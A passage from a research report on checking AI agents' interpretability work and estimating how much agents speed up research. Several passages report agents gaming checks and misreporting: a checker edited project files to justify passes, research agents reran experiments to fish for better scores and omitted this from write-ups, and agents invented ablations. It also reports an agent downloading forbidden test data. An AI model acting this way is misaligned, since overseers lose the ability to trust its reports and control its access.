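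The researchers propose a measure that needs no reference answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend, and then separately the weights that determine what the heads copy. The distance between the heads is the average change in the model's predictions over the two swaps. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. For one head, the score is

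$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means that the head is more like the members of another group.

On the five tasks scored this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. On four of the five, higher-scoring groupings also tended to match the experts' more closely, so a team could use the measure to choose the best of several runs. However, the measure covers only attention heads and tests only how they are grouped, so the score doesn't change if an agent misdescribes what the heads do.

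### An agent that checks the work

Bai and colleagues built a more general checker, MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code and uses Goodfire's notebook software. It reads a project's plan, code and report and answers a list of yes-or-no questions. Some are about coherence, such as whether the code follows the plan and whether the conclusions match the recorded results. For reproducibility, it checks the code, and a fresh agent repeats the work without seeing the original report and must get numbers within 5% of the original ones. For generality, it checks whether a finding holds on at least one other model or input, or whether a new method works on a similar task.

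In ten of the 30 test projects, agents replicated published work. In another ten, they explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were sets of code from published human research. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had at least one coherence problem. The standard was strict, since a project could fail for leaving out error bars, and an item passed only if MechEvalAgent passed it in all three of its runs. The human research did only slightly better than the agents' work, passing 79% of the items, compared with 75% for the agents' replications and 76% for their open-ended projects.

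MechEvalAgent agreed with the human checkers on more than 80% of items. When it could read a project but not run the code, agreement dropped to about 45%. MechEvalAgent also took less time than the human checkers, usually under half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, plus 51 that they had missed. In a project on acronyms, for example, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. In one of the 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed, an agent had credited a neuron with an effect of +0.13 across a whole multilingual task, but the figure came only from the translation part.

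The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many problems nobody found. MechEvalAgent found 77% of the problems that people found. If it found the same share of all problems, and all 118 of its own were real, the total would be

$$\frac{118}{67/87} \approx 153$$

Together, the people and the agent found 138 problems, which leaves about 15 that both missed. The true number missed is probably higher, because a problem that is hard for a person to notice is often hard for an agent too.

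The comparison has other weaknesses. Three of the paper's authors did the human checking, with only one assigned to each project. MechEvalAgent also had some of the optimistic bias it was supposed to detect. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and the team had to restrict its access. Tan acknowledges that the team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

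### A checking procedure

A team can put these checks in order, so that people spend their time on results that have already passed the cheaper ones.

The first step is to rerun the code on a clean machine. This catches missing files, broken notebooks and numbers that the code never produced. It misses what *Beyond Execution* (2026) calls "methodological hallucinations", in which the code runs without errors but breaks the rules of the experiment. An agent that runs out of memory might switch to a smaller dataset. Rerunning the acronym project's code would presumably have given 0.66 every time. A second agent has to redo the work from the plan to expose a problem like that.

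Next, the team should write down what the explanation predicts for inputs the agent hasn't seen, and then test those predictions. This catches explanations that fit only the original prompts, like the label for the head in Pythia-160M. The test can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same answers. It also works only if the agent hasn't seen the inputs, so the team should keep them somewhere the agent can't reach. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoveryAgent* that their research agent had downloaded the test data for a protein task, although they had told it not to. They went back to an earlier saved state and blocked the download.

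An explanation that passes may still describe something the network doesn't use, so the third step is to change the parts it describes and compare the effect with that of changing random parts. In one project that Bai and colleagues checked, removing the claimed circuit for recognising unanswerable questions had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. Interventions can miss a part that matters if backup heads take over. A large effect shows only that the part matters, unless the explanation predicted how the output would change.

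Fourth, the team can test the agent's whole procedure on a network with a planted mechanism, as Khan and colleagues did. They used networks that a compiler had produced from short programs. Further training had made the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known place. The researchers left out the Mary and John task because agents might remember the answer. Two language models graded each explanation, and the researchers used the lower grade because they considered accepting a false mechanism worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. This test exposes agents that regularly give convincing but false explanations, but it provides less evidence about any particular claim concerning a real model.

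The fifth step is to have a separate agent criticize the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists superficial self-review among the ways research agents fail. Goodfire has used critics during and after experiments, and in one case GPT-5 found a mistake in code written by Claude Sonnet 4.

Critics need the full record of the work to find false claims in a report. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, falsified half of them to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the full record and 0.27 with only the report. In a second test, eight people had an hour each to find errors planted in a paper. The four who could question an auditing agent found 3.5 on average, and the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. Neither test involved interpretability, and both used planted errors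 that contradicted the record. A critic may do much worse when the experiment was badly designed and the record agrees with the report.

Critics also raise false alarms. In *YouRA* (2026), people confirmed 203 of the 270 warnings from an automatic fabrication detector, or 75%. Criticism can also cause fabrication. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, the agent writing the paper often invented them, and the paper's review score went up. Any experiment an agent adds in response to a critic should therefore go back to the first step.

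Finally, people should read a random sample of the accepted results, along with some on which the checks disagreed. They should also read a few rejected results to learn how often the procedure discards something true. People are better placed to notice that a conclusion is too broad or that the question wasn't worth asking. But in the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira review, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors inserted into manuscripts.

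Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence when the reviewer misses some errors. Suppose a perfect reviewer reads a sample of 30 accepted results and finds nothing wrong. The team can then be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all accepted results are wrong. If the reviewer notices only a third of the wrong ones, that limit rises to nearly 30%.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose agents make 200 claims, of which 50 are true, and a check accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It then accepts 45 true claims and 30 false ones, so only 60% of the accepted claims are true. This share is low even though the check is right about most claims of either kind, because the agents made three times as many false claims as true ones.

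A second check with the same error rates does much better if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The odds that a claim is true are multiplied by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ each time it passes:

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 4.5 = 1.5 \qquad\qquad 1.5 \times 4.5 = 6.75$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are the same as 60%, and odds of 6.75 to 1 are about 87%. But the second check may instead be fooled by many of the same claims:

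| Illustrative case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| One check | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Two independent checks | 40.5 | 6 | 87% |
| The second check passes 60% of the false claims that passed the first | 40.5 | 18 | 69% |
| The second check makes exactly the same mistakes | 45 | 30 | 60% |

Reading all 200 claims at 2.2 hours each would take 440 hours. Reading only those that pass two independent checks would take about 102 hours, but the checks would discard nine or ten true claims. A team that can improve only one thing should reduce the share of false claims that pass. If a single check passed 10% of false claims instead of 20%, 75% of the accepted claims would be true. If it instead passed every true claim but still passed 20% of the false ones, 62.5% of the accepted claims would be true.

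Language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, it comes to 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel as a whole was no better than its best member.

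The models in that test are now old, and judging sentences is different from checking an experiment. But better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira sensibly had one company's models check the work of another's, but Kohli's panel was more varied and was still worth only about two votes.

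The circuit test shows how this can happen in interpretability. Claude and GPT-5 come from different companies, but both had memorized the same published circuit, so the agent could have repeated a mistake in the paper and the judge could have accepted it. The result of an intervention doesn't depend on what a model has memorized, so a team that already has one critic will usually gain more from an intervention than from a second critic, provided somebody confirms that the intervention ran.

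### Whether interpretability is easier to verify

Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because they can test causal claims in software. Others go further and argue that agents guided by an automatic score could develop new interpretability methods with little need for human checking.

The score would come from questions about a model that are expensive to answer but cheap to mark. One example is which of a thousand training examples would improve the model the most. Researchers could find the answer once by brute force and then use it to mark any number of methods. One agent would study the model and develop a method. A second agent would then answer questions that the first had never seen, both with the method and without it. In simplified form, the method's score would be

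$$R = (A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}) + \lambda\,(C_{\text{without}} - C_{\text{with}})$$

where $A$ is the second agent's accuracy, $C$ is the compute it uses and $\lambda$ is the value placed on saving compute. A probe for one property would usually score badly, because the unseen questions would be about something else. To do well, a method would have to capture something general about how the model works.

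Many other alignment problems have no such score. For example, researchers can't measure whether a model would willingly accept correction until they define what that means, and finding the definition is much of the research.

The argument is convincing for questions that have checkable answers. It is weaker when a language model judges the answers, because agents that optimise against a judge can learn its biases instead of learning about the network. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes agents that develop models for other agents to interpret, and uses language models in its tests. Its developers say it is unclear how well those tests measure what people can understand, and suggest making them more robust to increasingly sophisticated agents.

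Some of the most important questions are also hard to answer. If a model were pursuing a goal over months, short test questions might never involve the parts of the network that represent the goal. A method could then score very well on those questions without detecting the goal.

Even when the experiments are correct, drawing a conclusion about safety from them takes judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that don't intend sabotage are likely to produce convincing research with systematic errors, and that these will be harder to find than people's errors. Its examples of tasks that are hard to supervise are drawing conclusions about alignment from proxies and combining many pieces of evidence that aren't independent. An automatic test can confirm that suppressing a feature makes a model blackmail people less often in an experiment, but someone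 still has to decide whether that makes the model safe to release.

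## Estimating how much agents speed research up

If agents run experiments ten times as fast, a project still won't finish ten times as fast, because people have to choose the question and check the answer. Amdahl's law, a rule that engineers first applied to computer programs that benefit only partly from extra processors, gives the size of the gain. When a share $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

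$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If $p$ is half the job, $S$ can't exceed 2, however large $s$ becomes.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of researchers' time: 20 to choose the question, 50 to run experiments and 30 to check the results. If agents cut the experiments to 5 hours, the project takes 55 hours and the speed-up is 1.8. But agents also tend to produce more results, which somebody has to check. If the extra output raises checking to 45 hours, the speed-up falls to 1.4. At 75 hours of checking, the agents save no time.

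| Illustrative case | Choosing | Running | Checking | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Agents run the experiments | 20 | 5 | 30 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Agents also create more to check | 20 | 5 | 45 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Experiments take no time at all | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Experiments take 5 hours and checking halves | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 2.5 |

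Once agents run the experiments, checking takes up more than half of the remaining time. Halving the checking time saves 15 hours, three times as much as eliminating the 5 hours still spent on experiments.

The speed-up of 1.4 assumes that the extra output is worth nothing. If the 45 hours of checking instead yield 1.5 times as many sound results, the team produces 2.1 times as many per hour as before. A team has to decide whether to count finished projects or sound results before it can say how much faster it has become.

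### METR's review of Anthropic

Most of the evidence on real speed-ups comes from AI research in general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

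Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

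Faster progress could also come from more computing power or more staff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

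Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the result is higher than some well-informed people expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. The company said publicly in August that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version of the same document implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

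The result applies only loosely to interpretability. Researchers can rarely score an explanation automatically, as Anthropic can with a new model, and a university group can run far fewer agents than Anthropic. Faster AI development also gives interpretability researchers new models to explain sooner, so they may have to work faster to keep up.

### OpenAI's task completion rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, looks at how well agents do individual research tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

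A completion rate isn't a speed-up, because a researcher has to find out which attempts failed and then do those tasks another way. Suppose a task takes a person $t$ hours, an agent succeeds with probability $q$, and checking an attempt takes $c$ hours. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected time is

$$c + (1-q)\,t$$

Delegating saves time only if the checking time $c$ is less than $qt$, the success rate multiplied by the time the task takes without an agent. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, the limit is about 1.4 hours. With half an hour of checking, the expected time is 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If checking took 2.2 hours, the average that Bai and colleagues needed for an interpretability project, the expected time would be 3.8 hours, longer than working alone. In practice a failed attempt may contain useful code, which would reduce the expected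 time.

Agents' success rate also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI estimates it at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Interpretability projects involve both, since training an autoencoder requires much the same monitoring as any other training run, and recording and replacing activations often requires changing the code that runs the model. A team that uses standard libraries for this may see a much higher success rate than one that has to write its own code for a new model.

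Measures of how much agents are used can be even more misleading. In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) gave a figure of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in the company's research organisation. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends all night on a broken experiment adds to the total. OpenAI's report acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

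### InnovationEval

Completing assigned tasks is easier than finding a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can match an innovation by human researchers. The innovation was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The SDPO paper was too recent for the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one.

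Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the part of it that followed the rules achieved only 15% at similar training times. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up and Sol left them out, so the researchers had to check every result.

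Newer models didn't fully match SDPO either, although they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Agents therefore had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out.

This result comes from one innovation, and a harder or easier one could give a very different percentage. It is most relevant to researchers developing new interpretability methods, such as a better way to turn activations into words, and less relevant to a team applying an existing method to a new model. The 15% doesn't measure time saved, but the misleading reports would waste time in either kind of project.

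### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. A model proposes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs it on one GPU. The model reads the result and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 GPU-hours or five days have passed. The baseline for each problem is the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent.

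They compared a model and an expert by how much compute each needed to reach the same score:

$$m = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needed}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needed}}$$

If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, then $m = 2$. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. For the best models available at each time, $m$ doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

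The quality of the final result relative to the expert's has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. A model can reach an expert's score in half the time and then improve very little.

If researchers spend all 50 experimental hours of the 100-hour project running one experiment after another, a multiplier of 2.3 from better choices would cut those hours to about 22, for an overall speed-up of only 1.4. The calculation also assumes that the advantage carries over to interpretability, where there is seldom a score to guide the next experiment.

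Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this by hiding the scoring method on four of the problems. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts the model was compared with could still see their scores, so 0.54 is probably too low. If hiding the score also halved Opus 5.5's multiplier, the speed-up on the 100-hour project would be 7%.

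Models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This would be a serious weakness in work on autoencoders, whose features often don't reappear in a second run.

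None of the 540 model submissions classified in TasteVal contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that people would have been more inventive on these problems. The problems may have rewarded good combinations of known methods. People also chose the problems, so TasteVal provides no evidence about the 20 hours at the start of the project.

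### Why the estimates disagree

People who work with agents often report much larger gains than these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, in which the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced that model, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6x.

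People misjudge their own speed, which is one reason to discount self-reports. In an early-2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes this partly to inexperience with the tools, so the error may be smaller now. But METR still gives staff surveys little weight. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* discounts a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

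People may also misjudge a task's value even when they correctly estimate how long it would have taken by hand. Kwa gives the example of redoing a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check. An agent might do this in an hour instead of the two days a person would need, but nobody would have done it without the agent. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can ask for a plot of every attention head on a thousand prompts and then look at only three of the plots.

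Output measures have a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa tries to work out the gain in research with a standard economic formula:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here $M$ is the factor by which the amount of code increases, and $\beta$ is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a researcher's output rises 2.8 times, which exceeds the limit of 2 that Amdahl's law sets when half the work is not sped up. Under this formula, researchers can substitute one kind of work for another, for example by running ten rough experiments instead of spending a day designing a good one.

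Kwa argues that something like this must be happening, because if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, people would have no use for more than twice as much code. The argument holds only if the new code is as useful as the old. In the METR experiment, developers who used AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed piece of work. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

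Even a correct figure for researchers isn't the speed-up of the whole field, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a suggestion by Greenblatt that AI progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With compute fixed, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would then speed up progress by

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

The same laboratory could therefore have 2.8 times the output per researcher, eight times the code and 1.8 times the progress. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, similarly argues that when engineers work faster, hardware and verification limit progress more. An interpretability team that patches a small model needs little compute, so compute should hold it back less than it does a company training large models, but checking may hold it back more.

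Task benchmarks can overstate or understate how much agents speed up research. Their designers choose problems that a computer can score, which favors agents. But the tests may also give an agent less time or worse tools than a researcher would, and they don't measure any gain from people and agents working together. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

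### Evidence closer to interpretability

None of these figures directly measures time saved in interpretability research. Studies that score only an interpretability agent's answers don't measure it either. An agent that chooses a good feature 80% of the time could save or waste a week of a researcher's time, depending on how long it takes to spot the bad choices.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most relevant evidence on choosing research questions. It tests whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs on which they had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The test measures agreement with experts rather than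 which projects turned out well, and experts can share a mistaken view of what is promising. Still, the result gives teams little reason to let models choose their research questions yet.

Bai and colleagues recorded how long checking took. Their checking agent was much faster than people but missed some of the problems that people found, so a team that replaced its human checkers with the agent would save time partly by accepting more errors. If people checked everything again, the agent would save time only if it helped them work faster.

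### Measuring a team's own speed-up

A team can get a more relevant figure by measuring its own work. The simplest start is to log hours separately for choosing questions, writing instructions for agents, running experiments, repairing failed runs and checking results. The log should include abandoned projects, because otherwise a team that starts ten projects and finishes only the two easiest will look faster than it is. It should also record elapsed days, since an agent can save a researcher 20 hours of work without the project finishing any sooner if the researcher is too busy to read the results.

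The log should also include the agents' costs. Some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen's TechRadar article on OpenAI's figures (2026). That would buy about 150 hours of a person's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

A team can estimate how much agents speed up its research by describing comparable projects in pairs and tossing a coin to decide which project in each pair may use agents. Each description gives the question, the model and the standard for a finished result. The team has to write both descriptions before the toss, because otherwise people will tend to give agents the projects that suit agents. Comparing this year's hours with last year's would mix the effect of agents with everything else that changed.

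Comparing paired projects can take a lot of work. If the logarithm of the ratio of hours within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.5, one project will often take more than one and a half times as long as its partner for reasons unrelated to agents. A team would then need about 20 pairs to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true speed-up of 1.4 at the 5% significance level. If each project takes 100 hours without agents and 70 with them, the experiment would take 3,400 hours, or nearly two person-years. Detecting a speed-up of 1.8 would take only about eight pairs. Small teams could instead randomise shorter tasks, such as labelling a circuit or reproducing one published result, but they would miss any time lost in fitting the pieces together.

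Researchers may also refuse to work without agents. Kwa reports that developers' preference for using AI has prevented METR from running another randomised trial. A team whose researchers refuse can instead compare two ways of using agents, for example by supervising them in half the projects and letting them run alone in the others. This doesn't measure the total speed-up, but it may be more useful, since the team is unlikely to stop using agents.

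Finally, the team should count only results that survive checking, and divide by all the hours it spent:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{R_{\text{agents}} / H_{\text{agents}}}{R_{\text{without}} / H_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of surviving results and $H$ is the number of hours, including those spent on results that failed. Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours without agents and reports 10 results, of which 8 survive, and spends another 1,000 hours with agents and reports 30, of which 12 survive. The real speed-up is 1.5, although counting all reported results would give 3. The same checks should apply to both groups, and the checkers shouldn't know which projects used agents. Since even good checks miss errors, the team should also see a few months later whether other people could build on the results.

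If the speed-up is disappointing, the log and the count can help find the cause. If the log shows that agents have cut a typical project from 100 hours to 55 but the measured speed-up is only 1.2, each project is yielding about a third fewer sound results than before. The team would then do better to find out why than to run more agents.

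## Judging what more money and people would bring

A team can measure what agents do for its own output, but a funder has to predict what would happen if the whole field had more people or more compute. Economists have a standard equation for this, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{-\beta}\, I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is what the field has achieved so far, and the left side is the proportional growth rate of $A$. $I$ is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a scaling constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

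If $\lambda$ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of staff, so ten times the researchers produce $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the output, or about a third as much per researcher as before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles the number of goods made, but a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

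If $\beta$ is 1, the growth rate halves every time the field doubles what it has achieved. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, restoring the old rate would take four times as many researchers. Computer chips are the best-known example. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimated that each doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

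Nobody has estimated these exponents for interpretability. For research in general, Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier estimates. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding inputs. The other review found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas. An exponent of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable illustration, but the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.8, which would change the 3.2 to 2.0 or 6.3.

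The equation also implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers this implausible because some steps have to wait for others. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can't design the second experiment until the first has ruled something out, and more colleagues won't shorten that wait. Copies of one AI model are also limited because they share biases and tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Finding a goal planted in a model would be a good test problem for interpretability.

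### When labour can't replace compute

Interpretability needs both labour $L$ and compute $K$. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two with a formula that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

$$I = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

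The weight $\gamma$ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity $\sigma$ describes how easily one can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, the formula reduces to

$$I = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}$$

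Suppose a field starts with one unit each of labour and compute, and no effort is duplicated, so output is $I$. Ten times the labour gives $2/(1 + 0.1) = 1.8$ times the output, and no amount of labour gives more than 2. At the start, 10% more of either input raises output by 4.8%. Once the field has ten times the labour, another 10% of labour adds only 0.8%, while 10% more compute adds 9%, so compute has become the bottleneck. If some effort is duplicated, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, ten times the labour gives about 1.35 times the output.

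The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities, with compute held fixed.

| Elasticity (illustrative, equal weights) | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.89 | 1.40 | 2.9 | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and GPU prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and they measured how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They got an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute.

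Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Variations on the original version gave estimates between 0.89 and 2.77. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike the original estimate, is below 1, although by less than the margin of error.

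The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant, but a changing one could badly distort the estimate near zero. Whitfill and Wu both belong to Cunningham's group, which now calls their finding inconclusive.

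Other researchers have borrowed an elasticity from elsewhere in the economy. A common estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI progress to five or six times its present speed if compute stayed fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this limit is too low. Unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failures early, options that a washing machine factory doesn't have. The largest training runs have also grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so if progress depended on experiments of that size, it should have slowed over the past decade. Forethought prefers a range equivalent to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, but bases it on judgement rather than new data and calls the note rough.

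The question was still open in autumn 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published that October, assumes that research tasks can't easily replace one another and leaves the role of experimental compute to later work. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* proposes an alternative to the CES formula, but researchers can't yet measure its most important parameter either.

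A funder may not need to wait for a settled estimate of the elasticity, because doubling the labour raises output by between 33% and 47% at every value in the table except zero. The estimates diverge widely only for much larger increases in labour. For an ordinary grant, the funder needs to know whether extra labour on the project would achieve nothing without more compute. That may be true of training cross-layer transcoders for a 27-billion-parameter model, but it is not true of looking for a circuit in GPT-2 small.

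Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability needs unusually little compute, because researchers don't have to train the language models they study and can reuse an expensive autoencoder many times. If AI makes research labour cheap, Nanda expects compute to limit AI research in general, which should hurt interpretability less than other areas. This holds only if people can check all the extra work. If checking is scarce too, it belongs in the formula as a third input with its own limit.

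### How large the field is

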